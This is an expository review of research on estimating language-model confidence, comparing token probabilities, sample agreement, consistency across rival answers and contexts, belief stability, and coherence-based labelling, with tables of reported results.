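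First-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The measure is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. If ten tokens are equally likely and the rest have zero probability, it is 0.5.

Gabriel and Wang compared this with agreement among ten more samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7. A separate model grouped the answers by meaning, and agreement was the share of samples that matched the original answer. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions. Another language model graded the answers against reference answers.

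The table gives the AUROC of each measure, the correlation between them, and the increase in AUROC when a logistic regression used both measures instead of first-token confidence alone.

| Questions and model | First-token confidence | Agreement | Correlation | Gain from adding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.76 | 0.017 |
| PopQA, Mistral | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.59 | 0.009 |
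| PopQA, Qwen | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.75 | 0.012 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.74 | 0.019 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.54 | 0.045 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.67 | 0.021 |

First-token confidence did better than agreement in all six cases, but only three of the differences were statistically significant, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. Stated confidence was weaker, with a mean AUROC of 0.700. The last column shows how much agreement adds to first-token confidence. By the same figures, adding first-token confidence to agreement would gain about 0.048, more than twice as much.

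The gains from agreement tend to be larger where first-token confidence is weaker. We would expect this if sampling mostly makes up for the faults of first-token confidence, but lower scores also leave more room for improvement. First-token confidence can be too high or too low. It is too high when a model is split between "James Watt" and "James Nasmyth", because both answers begin with the same word. It can also be too low when the model strongly favors one answer but could phrase it as "The Clyde" or "River Clyde". Agreement between complete answers corrects both faults, but measuring it with only ten samples adds random error.

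The gains may also be slightly overstated, because Gabriel and Wang fitted each combined predictor within its own set of 1,000 questions and mention no separate test questions. They caution that their results may not hold for long answers, larger models or questions that come with reference documents. The experiment is strong evidence that agreement adds little to a good token measure for short answers, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of essays or long calculations.

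### Why combining the two can still help

A gain from adding agreement is consistent with the sampling argument, which assumes that the answer distribution itself is held fixed, because experiments control only for an imperfect measure of that distribution. Suppose half of a model's answers have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.5, and that these probabilities match how often the answers are right. A confidence measure correctly identifies which half an answer belongs to 80% of the time. Agreement is equally accurate, and its errors are independent of the confidence measure's.

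When the confidence reading is high, the answer has an 82% chance of being right. That chance rises to 88% if agreement is also high and falls to 70% if agreement is low. So agreement is informative even when the confidence reading is fixed, but it would add nothing if the evaluator knew whether the true probability was 0.9 or 0.5.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of this sort. Its method, CoCoA, multiplies a measure of the model's uncertainty about one output by that output's average dissimilarity to other samples. An answer therefore gets a high uncertainty score only if the model gives it a low probability and it differs from the other samples. Multiplying the two measures worked better than adding them.

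The experiments tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on question answering, translation and summarisation. The score measures how much the average quality of the answers improves when an evaluator discards the most uncertain ones, up to half of them. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is as good as a perfect ranking. The table averages the results over the three models, using the version of CoCoA based on the probability of the whole output.

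| Measure | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the output | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Similarity to other samples | 0.467 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
| Both (CoCoA) | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |
| Both, with similarity predicted from one output | 0.481 | 0.499 | 0.303 |

The largest gain over probability alone is 0.128, for translation. A sentence usually has many good translations, so the probability of one exact string is an especially poor measure of how sure the model is about the meaning. Good summaries can also differ, for example by emphasising different parts of a document. That may explain why similarity alone was nearly useless for summarisation with two of the three models, although it still improved the combined score.

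The last row is the best evidence about where the gain comes from. Vashurin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the similarity score from the model's internal activations for a single output. Training required samples but no labels for which answers were correct. On new questions, the network needed only one output and kept about three-quarters of the gain in question answering, over 90% in translation and over 60% in summarisation. Most of the information gained from extra samples could therefore be recovered from the model's activations during one answer, although the output's probability did not reflect it.

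For two of the three models, the predicted similarity was a better guide to translation quality than the sampled similarity. This may be because the network smooths out the random error from using few samples. It might also pick up other signs of difficulty in the activations, so its success is not a pure test of the sampling argument.

### Testing the consistency hypothesis

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind many of these methods that correct outputs resemble other outputs more than incorrect ones do. They used eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and turning questions into database queries. For each item they drew 30 outputs, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and usually measured similarity by the share of words two outputs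 had in common.

They tested three versions of the hypothesis. In the first, correct outputs resemble other correct outputs more closely than incorrect outputs do. In the second, correct outputs resemble each other more closely than incorrect outputs resemble each other. In the third, correct outputs resemble all the other outputs more closely than incorrect ones do. The third is the most useful in practice because an evaluator can calculate each output's resemblance to the others without knowing which are correct. On average, all three versions held on every dataset. The difference was largest for resemblance to correct outputs, which is unsurprising because correct outputs usually share an answer.

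Xiao and colleagues then used an output's average similarity to the others as a confidence score. The table compares AUROCs on three datasets, with the geometric mean as that average.

| Dataset | Average token probability | P(True) | Similarity to other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Spider (database queries) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

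Similarity outperformed the other measures in each comparison, but Xiao and colleagues never combined it with them or compared outputs with equal confidence. The results support the hypothesis that consistency predicts correctness, but don't show how much it adds to the other measures. Average token probability is also a weak baseline, because it doesn't pool probability across different wordings of the same answer.

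The grading may also have favored similarity. For question answering, Xiao and colleagues counted an output as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so word overlap affected both the similarity score and the grade. This can't explain the result for database queries, which they graded by running each query and checking its output.

### Reasoning models

Combining agreement with stated confidence produces the largest gains in reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of working before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three of these models on 17 tasks. They asked for a percentage confidence with each answer and averaged the percentages from the samples that gave the most common answer. Their combined score was the simple average of this figure and agreement.

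Del and colleagues emphasise that combining agreement and stated confidence from two samples beats the stated confidence from a single sample by 0.129 in mathematics. Part of that improvement comes from averaging two stated confidences instead of using one. The table compares scores that use the same number of samples, to isolate the contribution of agreement.

| Subject and samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Both | Gain from adding agreement |
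|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.108 |
| Mathematics, 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 | 0.070 |
| Science, 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.044 |
| Science, 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 | 0.037 |
| Humanities, 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.045 |
| Humanities, 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.044 |

The advantage in mathematics depends heavily on 60 problems from AIME, an American competition. With eight samples, the gain was 0.124 on those problems but only 0.038 and 0.049 on the two larger mathematics tasks, similar to the gains in the other subjects. The AIME figures are also much less certain than the rest because they come from so few problems.

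Del and colleagues found that agreement and stated confidence became more correlated as they drew more samples, and they suggest that both converge on a shared notion of uncertainty. Averaging would produce some of this increase anyway, because it removes random error that hides the relationship. But in the humanities, the gain from combining the two signals barely changed between two samples and eight, which random error in the stated percentages can't easily explain. The percentages probably omit some information about how often the model reaches each answer, even when more of them are collected.

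Token confidence has different faults on long chains of reasoning. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards chains with low token confidence and found that much of what the method detected was chain length. Shorter chains are more often correct, so the method can improve accuracy even if token confidence poorly measures the probability of the answer.

Althoubi found that higher token probability can count against an answer being correct. He ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and fitted a predictor of correctness that used six signals, including agreement and length. Higher probability for the answer's tokens counted in favour of the answer with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. In the larger Qwen3-32B, it counted against the answer in both modes.

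The six signals together were also no better than agreement alone on the four benchmarks that Althoubi had not used for fitting, where they changed the AUROC by an average of −0.0003 across eight models. Gabriel and Wang found the reverse, that agreement added little to token confidence. The two results are consistent if agreement and token confidence both estimate the same distribution, since first-token confidence estimates it well for a short factual answer but poorly after a long chain of reasoning.

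### New information or a better measurement?

Most of the gain from agreement seems to come from correcting poor confidence measures. The gain is small where token probabilities are close to the probability of the answer, and larger where wording or reasoning makes them differ. The network that predicted similarity from one output also kept most of the gain without drawing any new samples.

Whether agreement among samples adds information depends on what the evaluator already knows. An evaluator who has only a stated percentage learns from ten samples roughly how often the model gives each answer, and Del and colleagues' results suggest that this can add about 0.04 to AUROC even after averaging eight percentages. The samples would add nothing if the evaluator already knew the model's full distribution over answers. None of these experiments held that distribution fixed, and with long reasoning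 an evaluator could only approximate it by drawing a great many samples.

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model gives an answer would not show how often such answers are right. Ding's audit found that models can be wrong on many questions where their samples strongly agree. The sampling argument also covers only a single prompt. A reworded prompt or a related question has its own answer distribution, which the original prompt's distribution does not determine, so agreement across prompts could provide information that no number of repeated samples from the original prompt would.

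## Do consistent answers to different questions add information beyond confidence?

A model asked in separate prompts might give a 90% chance that an engineer grew up in Glasgow and an 85% chance that he grew up in Edinburgh. An evaluator can't work out either number from the other, however many samples they draw.

The answer about Edinburgh can therefore help predict whether the answer about Glasgow is right. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in its answers to 1,000 questions. Of these, 500 are on familiar topics, and it gets 95% of them right. The other 500 are on unfamiliar topics, where it guesses and gets half right. When asked separately about a rival answer, it rejects the rival 90% of the time on familiar topics but only 30% on unfamiliar ones. Assume that, within each group, whether it rejects the rival is independent of whether its answer is right. Its overall accuracy is then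 72.5%, but 84% where it rejects the rival and 56% where it accepts the rival, although its confidence is 90% throughout.

The rival helps here because the 90% figure does not distinguish knowing from guessing. The rival would add nothing if the evaluator's confidence measure already separated the two.

### What a contradiction proves

A model that says an engineer grew up in Glasgow but never set foot in Scotland must be wrong at least once, and we can tell this without knowing anything about him. If the model instead says that he grew up in Glasgow and spent his childhood in Scotland, the answers are consistent, but both could still be false, so consistency doesn't rule out error.

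This asymmetry is easiest to see with a statement and its negation, since exactly one of them is true. A model that accepts one and rejects the other is right about both or wrong about both, while a model that accepts or rejects both is right about exactly one.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested such pairs on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, such as whether a text implies a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. For every label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs. They determined Qwen3.8-27B's answers from the probabilities it gave "yes" and "no" as the next token. The model answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in four.

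Those 200 contradictions mean that at least 200 of the model's 960 answers were wrong, so its accuracy was at most 79%. The other 280 pairs could each contain no errors or two, and if they all contained two, accuracy would be 21%. Contradictions alone can't narrow this range. Consistent pairs are more accurate than contradictory ones only if the model is usually right when it is consistent, and checking this requires the correct answers.

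The results also show that low confidence doesn't fully account for contradiction. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one, but Qwen's sums were off by 0.293 on average. The average error was 0.296 when the statement's probability was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.272 when it was within 0.1 of zero or one. Li and colleagues ran the same test on Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's average error fell from 0.142 in the first group to 0.018 in the second, so its confidence did predict much of its inconsistency.

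To hold confidence fixed, Li and colleagues also compared the two systems on 253 pairs where both gave the statement a similar probability. Jev was still much more consistent, missing by 0.028 compared with 0.257 for Qwen. But this comparison measures consistency, not correctness. When they took each system's most probable label as its answer, Jev matched the reference label on 63.8% of items and Qwen on 56.3%, a modest difference given how much more consistent Jev was.

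Some of Qwen's contradictions came from how its answers were read. When the model stated its probabilities in writing, it contradicted itself in 57 pairs instead of 200, and in 47 of the 57 it accepted both statements. An evaluator who finds a contradiction therefore knows that one of the recorded answers is wrong, but not that the model holds contradictory beliefs.

### Two routes to one probability

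Probabilities can contradict each other to different degrees. Potash measured the size of a contradiction as the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer calculated from its other answers. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to use their past records to judge how much to trust each one.

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash had generated the records from known probabilities, so he could compare each answer with the correct answer. He measured distances in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a distance of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. In the table, the gap is the distance between the direct and composed answers, and the error is the distance between the direct and correct answers.

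| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rank correlation of gap and error | Error when gap is at most 0.1 | Error when gap is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
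| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

The persistent gap is the part that rewording doesn't change. To estimate it from the items with three wordings, Potash treated each signed gap as a fixed part for that item plus random noise. The variance between wordings, averaged over items, estimates the noise variance σ². An average of three wordings still contains noise with a variance of σ²/3, so he subtracted that:

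persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − σ²/3

Suppose the gaps on every item are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 across the three wordings. Their mean is 0.2 and their variance is 0.09, so the persistent gap is √(0.2² − 0.09/3), or 0.1. If the gaps are 0.2 in all three wordings, the mean is the same but the persistent gap is 0.2. Four models had a persistent gap clearly above zero: Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, by a small amount, GPT-6.1 Sol.

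For every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. However, GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5, and Opus had only four. The gap can be calculated without knowing the truth, so it could be a practical warning sign.

Potash points out that part of this relationship is automatic. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third:

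|direct − composed| ≤ |direct − truth| + |composed − truth|

If the answers are 60% and 78%, for example, their log-odds are 0.41 and 1.27, a gap of 0.86. Their errors must add up to at least 0.86, so at least one must be 0.43 or more. Answers that agree set no such minimum, so if both are 78%, the true probability could be 78% or 20%.

A rough calculation suggests that this alone could produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the gap and the direct answer's error, even if every item were equally hard. The calculation assumes that the errors of the direct and composed answers are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. The correlations that Potash found, from 0.40 to 0.62, are higher, but not by much. Errors common to both answers would lower the 0.37 figure, because they cancel out of the gap.

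Differences in difficulty could also explain some of the correlation. Some items state every probability, while others use words such as "usually". Across all the models, the direct answer's average error was 0.09 on items with numbers and 0.69 on items with words. The gaps were also larger on items with words. Potash calculated the correlations over both kinds of item together. An evaluator could have predicted a larger error from an item's vague words, without calculating the gap.

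The study doesn't control for confidence in its main results or appendices. The answers are probabilities, so a control would compare items with the same direct answer but different gaps. The study also measures error as distance from a known probability, rather than whether the answer to a factual question is right or wrong. It is good evidence that inconsistency accompanies inaccurate probabilities, but it doesn't show that inconsistency predicts false claims once confidence is fixed.

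Whether the direct or the composed answer is more accurate depends on the model. When the two differed by more than 0.5, the composed answer was closer to the truth on 64% of items for Gemini but 28% for Haiku. The two answers can also be close to each other because they share the same error. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were 0.08 from its composed ones on average but 0.34 from the truth, partly because Potash and the model assigned different numbers to words like "usually".

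An inconsistency between a model's answers sometimes reveals exactly what went wrong. One item gave a table of batteries from two production lines and asked what fraction would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. That rate is too high because more of those batteries came from the better line. DeepSeek's separate answers about each line were all correct, and combining them gives the right figure, 0.605.

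### Does good calibration guarantee consistency?

Matta and colleagues tested whether confidence measures obey the rules of probability. One rule is that a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. They applied this rule to two-step questions, such as "Which river runs through the town where the engineer was born?" They compared the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the final step when given the answer to the first. The final step should be easier, so confidence on it should be at least as high as on the full question.

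Confidence, measured by sample agreement, fell on 31% of questions for Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, the main model in the study. On a separate set of short factual questions, agreement was the best calibrated of three measures, but still not well calibrated. It typically differed from accuracy by 0.251, compared with 0.778 for stated confidence and 0.700 for P(True). Agreement also had a much higher AUROC, at 0.825, than stated confidence (0.559) or P(True) (0.596).

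Stated confidence broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions. The rate was low because the model reported nearly 100% for almost everything, which left little room for the numbers to fall, and not because stated confidence was more coherent. A simple count of violations would have made the worse measure look better.

The 31% figure probably overstates the model's incoherence. Suppose a model wrongly gives Glasgow as the engineer's birthplace and answers with 95% confidence that the river is the Clyde. If the prompt then states that he was born in Kilmarnock, the model's confidence about which river runs through that town might be only 60%. This drop doesn't violate the rules of probability, because the original answer didn't depend on any information about Kilmarnock. With only 16 samples per question, a small fall in agreement could also easily be due to chance.

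Better calibration also left some inconsistencies in place. When Matta and colleagues told LLaMA-3-8B to think step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212, but the average change in confidence between two wordings of a question barely moved, from 0.498 to 0.488. Calibration can improve without a similar improvement in consistency because it is an average over many questions, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out, while consistency depends on the confidences given for a single case. Matta and colleagues did not test whether coherent answers were more often correct, so their results do not show that consistency adds evidence of truth.

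They also added up the model's confidence in all the different answers it had given to a question. The total should be 100%, since only one answer could be correct, but stated confidence missed this by about 500 percentage points on average, typically totaling around 600%.

### Confidence in rival answers

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) use such excess confidence to correct the original answer. They think it often comes from suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little information about a topic, mentioning a claim makes the model more likely to accept it. For example, a model with no information about an actor might give 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% that he was born in 1990.

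Their method, called DiNCo, generates rival answers, asks for the model's confidence in each one separately, and divides the original confidence by the total:

normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the original answer, and the other c's are the confidences in rival answers. If c₀ is 0.9 and two rivals get 0.8 and 0.7, the normalised confidence is 0.9/2.4, or about 0.38. If the rivals get 0.05 each, the total is 1 and the confidence stays at 0.9. It is important to ask about each answer separately because a model given all the options together can make its confidences add up to 100%.

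The weights, w, prevent double counting. A separate classifier estimates whether each rival contradicts the original answer and whether it repeats another rival. Otherwise, "the city of Glasgow" would count against "Glasgow". Without the weights, AUROC for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions fell from 0.853 to 0.778, below the 0.817 for uncorrected P(True).

DiNCo then averages the normalised confidence with sample agreement. The table compares AUROCs on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA.

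| Model | P(True) | P(True), normalised | Sample agreement | DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.713 | 0.817 |

Normalising P(True) raised its AUROC by 0.058 on average. This is close to a test of whether confidence in rival answers adds information, because that is all the normalised score adds to the original confidence. If answers with higher P(True) are more often right, and confidence in the rival answers had no further connection with correctness, dividing by the total confidence could only make the ranking worse.

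Wang and Stengel-Eskin mostly compared scores instead of holding confidence fixed. In one exception, they observed that for Qwen3-8B, DiNCo ranked right answers above wrong ones even among answers with a P(True) of 1. This kind of comparison is needed to show that consistency adds information beyond confidence. However, DiNCo uses both sample agreement and rival answers, so either could have produced the difference.

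For Qwen3-8B, DiNCo gave better estimates with five samples and five rival answers than 100 samples of the original question did. This supports the idea that answers to related questions contain information that repeated answers to one question lack. A model can also give different results when it generates an answer than when it judges one. For 592 of 1,000 questions, Qwen3-8B gave its highest rating to the answer it was most likely to generate, but for the rest it rated another answer higher.

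Comparing rival answers again gave little or no gain over a good token-based measure. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for leading models, the probability of the exact answer string had an AUROC of 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while DiNCo scored 0.786 and 0.762. Normalising P(True) did help, raising its AUROC from 0.644 to 0.729 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.617 to 0.662 for Gemini, but P(True) was a much weaker measure to begin with. Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not test whether rival answers would improve a predictor that already used the string's probability.

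DiNCo was still better calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, was 0.089 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.263 for the string's probability. Better calibration is useful to an evaluator who wants to interpret 80% as an 80% chance, but it doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Answers that survive a change of context

Another way to test an answer is to change something that shouldn't affect it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a sentence on the same general topic before each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they remarked that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. Their score, Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), is one minus a distance between the answer distributions with and without the added sentences, scaled to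 run from zero to one.

C3 differs from sample agreement in principle. A model that names Glasgow half the time and Edinburgh half the time, whatever sentence comes first, has a perfect C3 but an agreement of only 0.5. In practice, a low C3 could partly reflect low agreement, because Wu and colleagues estimated each distribution from 30 samples, and random error can make two sets of samples look more different when the answers are widely spread.

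The table gives AUROCs averaged over 16 models.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Sample agreement | Agreement across rewordings | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
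| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

C3 scored higher than sample agreement on all six benchmarks, by 0.039 on average. Wu and colleagues compared the measures but did not combine them or match answers with equal confidence, so these results don't show how much information C3 adds beyond confidence. Stated confidence also performed close to chance on these benchmarks, so it was easy to outperform. Meyer and colleagues reported much higher figures for stated percentages, which suggests that the quality of stated confidence depends heavily on the model, the questions and the way of asking for it.

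Agreement across rewordings did worse than plain sample agreement on every benchmark, although it covers more than one prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the language model that wrote the rewordings, which can accidentally change a question's meaning. If so, some of the disagreement comes from differences between the questions rather than from doubtful answers. C3 may do better because adding a neutral sentence leaves the original question intact, though a sentence containing a hint would cause the same problem.

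C3 was least useful for high-school statistics, where its AUROC was 0.597. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that models tended to get wrong in the same way whatever the context. A firmly learned error can be as consistent across contexts as a correct answer.

Neighbor-Consistency Belief, a measure proposed in January 2026, was motivated by the finding that a model can answer a factual question correctly in every sample and still abandon the answer after mild interference from the context. Sample agreement was perfect for these facts, so it could not have distinguished the fragile answers from the robust ones. But the result concerns whether an answer withstands interference, and a robust answer isn't necessarily true.

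### Stability at equal confidence

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, went furthest in separating a claim's relations from its own probability. Their starting point is a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a belief should stay probable when the believer supposes anything they don't disbelieve. For a claim P that the model believes, they define stability as a proportion:

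stability of P = share of other claims x for which Pr(P given x) is above the belief threshold

The other claims are all those in the same test set that the model doesn't reject. If P stays above the threshold given 80 of 100 such claims, its stability is 0.8.

The probabilities come from probes that sort claims into true, false or neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented things, such as a city that doesn't exist. Dies and colleagues estimate Pr(P given x) by probing the model's activations for the sentence "Given x, P." The threshold is the lowest probability of truth that the probe assigns to any claim it classes as believed.

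Dies and colleagues tested 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on claims about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They first fitted a flexible curve to predict a claim's stability from its own probability, then tested the curve on claims left out of the fit. For the median model on each topic, probability explained 46% of the variation in stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for words.

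The same claims tended to be unusually stable or unstable for their probability across different models, which suggests that the rest was not all measurement noise. Between pairs of models, 99% of the correlations were positive, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31 for the three subjects. However, the models were tested on the same claims with the same kind of probe, so some of this agreement could come from the wording of the claims or from the probes.

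Dies and colleagues then controlled for confidence by pairing a more stable claim with a less stable one to which the model assigned a similar probability. A simulated user challenged the model's answer three times, and they recorded how much its probability changed at each step. The less stable claims changed more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from zero to one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely positive in 11, and was entirely negative in one.

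Stability may not measure how well claims support one another. Most of the claims about cities are unrelated. Supposing that Surat is in India shouldn't change the probability that Oslo is in Norway, so a perfectly rational believer's probability for Oslo would stay above the threshold for nearly every x. When the probe's estimate drops, the cause may be the extra words, much as answers in Wu and colleagues' experiment changed after an irrelevant sentence. Stability in this sense is more like C3 than like the coherence of the engineer's biography.

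The study also measured how much a model's support for a claim moved under challenge, whether up or down, rather than whether the claim was true. Dies and colleagues note that a false belief could be highly stable if it resisted all counterevidence. Their matched pairs are evidence that a model can hold two claims with equal confidence but stick to one more firmly. Testing whether that claim is also more likely to be true would require the same matching, with correctness as the outcome.

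## Does choosing answers that predict one another beat choosing each by its own confidence?

So far, consistency has served as a score for answers a model had already given. Researchers can also use it to choose the answers, by searching for the set whose answers best predict one another. If that set contains more right answers than the set of the most confident answer to each question, then confidence must lack some information about which answers are right.

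*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two ways of choosing with an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise with both burgers and fries, and nobody has it with only one. The other 70% have mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, split evenly among the four combinations. Taken separately, mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries, both by 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise with both is more common than mustard with ketchup (30% to 17.5%).

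Someone guessing a stranger's habits is therefore more likely to get both sauces right by saying mayonnaise twice. Yet saying mustard and ketchup would get more right on average, 0.7 out of two instead of 0.6. In general, if every answer's probability is accurate given everything known, choosing the most probable answer to each question maximises the expected number of right answers. Choosing the answers jointly can get more right on average only if the individual probabilities left something out. The missing information could be how the answers are related, but it could also be something simpler, such as what kind of answer the question calls for.

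### How internal coherence maximisation works

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, choose answers jointly with a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). They start with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training to answer questions. The method labels a set of claims true or false without using any correct labels. It searches for the labels with the highest score:

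score = α × Σ log P(label of claim i | all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

The sum is called mutual predictability. For each claim, a program puts all the other labelled claims into the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to the missing label. The sum is high if each label is easy to guess from the rest. The last term counts violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right. Without such rules, labelling every claim "true" could get a high score, because a label is easy to guess when all the others are the same. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

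Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them mix principles, for example by favouring honesty but also cheating, so their labels are hard to predict from one another. The other two each follow a single principle, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. The first scores higher because the model assigns its labels higher probabilities individually, so the final choice still depends on individual confidence.

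Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so the search proceeds one claim at a time:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical connection to those already labelled. The search can also return to a labelled claim, which allows it to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the other labelled claims.
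4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try each consistent pair of labels and keep the pair with the best score.
5. Keep the changes if they raise the total score. If they lower it by d, keep them with probability e^(−d/T).

T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step but only a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some such changes early helps the search escape labellings that no single change can improve.

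Wen and colleagues then trained the same model on the labels and tested it on new claims. The table compares the accuracy of this trained model, the untrained model, and a model trained on the correct labels (for Alpaca, labels from human annotators).

| Task | Untrained model | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on correct or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? (GSM8K) | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
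| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The fourth task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. The method was about 80% accurate, matching training on correct labels, while human annotators were 60% accurate.

### Where the gain comes from

The untrained model's near-chance scores on two of the three tasks in the table may understate its knowledge, because a pretrained model can fail just because the prompt doesn't make the task clear. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested this by putting a few example claims with random labels in the prompt. Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, so they can only help by showing the model what the task looks like.

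Random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between the untrained model with no examples and the same model with many correctly labelled ones. For Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within a percentage point of what correct labels achieved. For maths solutions, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones, so random labels left more of the improvement unexplained.

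Two other parts of ICM, bootstrapping and removing contradictions, closed most of the remaining gap. Bootstrapping puts the model's own answers from one round into the prompt for the next. A simple method that used both closed 83% to 100% of the original gap. It did not search for mutual predictability directly, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly.

Removing contradictions is the clearest case where relations between answers add information beyond the confidence in each. Suppose two solutions to one problem reach different answers, and a model gives the first a 70% chance of being right and the second 60%. If it judges them separately, it accepts both, and at least one must be wrong. A rule that they can't both be right makes it reject the second. Shrivastava and colleagues found that training on the untrained model's labels, corrected in this way, worked almost as well as training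 on correct labels for maths and Alpaca. The extra information came from the researchers, who knew which claims couldn't both be true.

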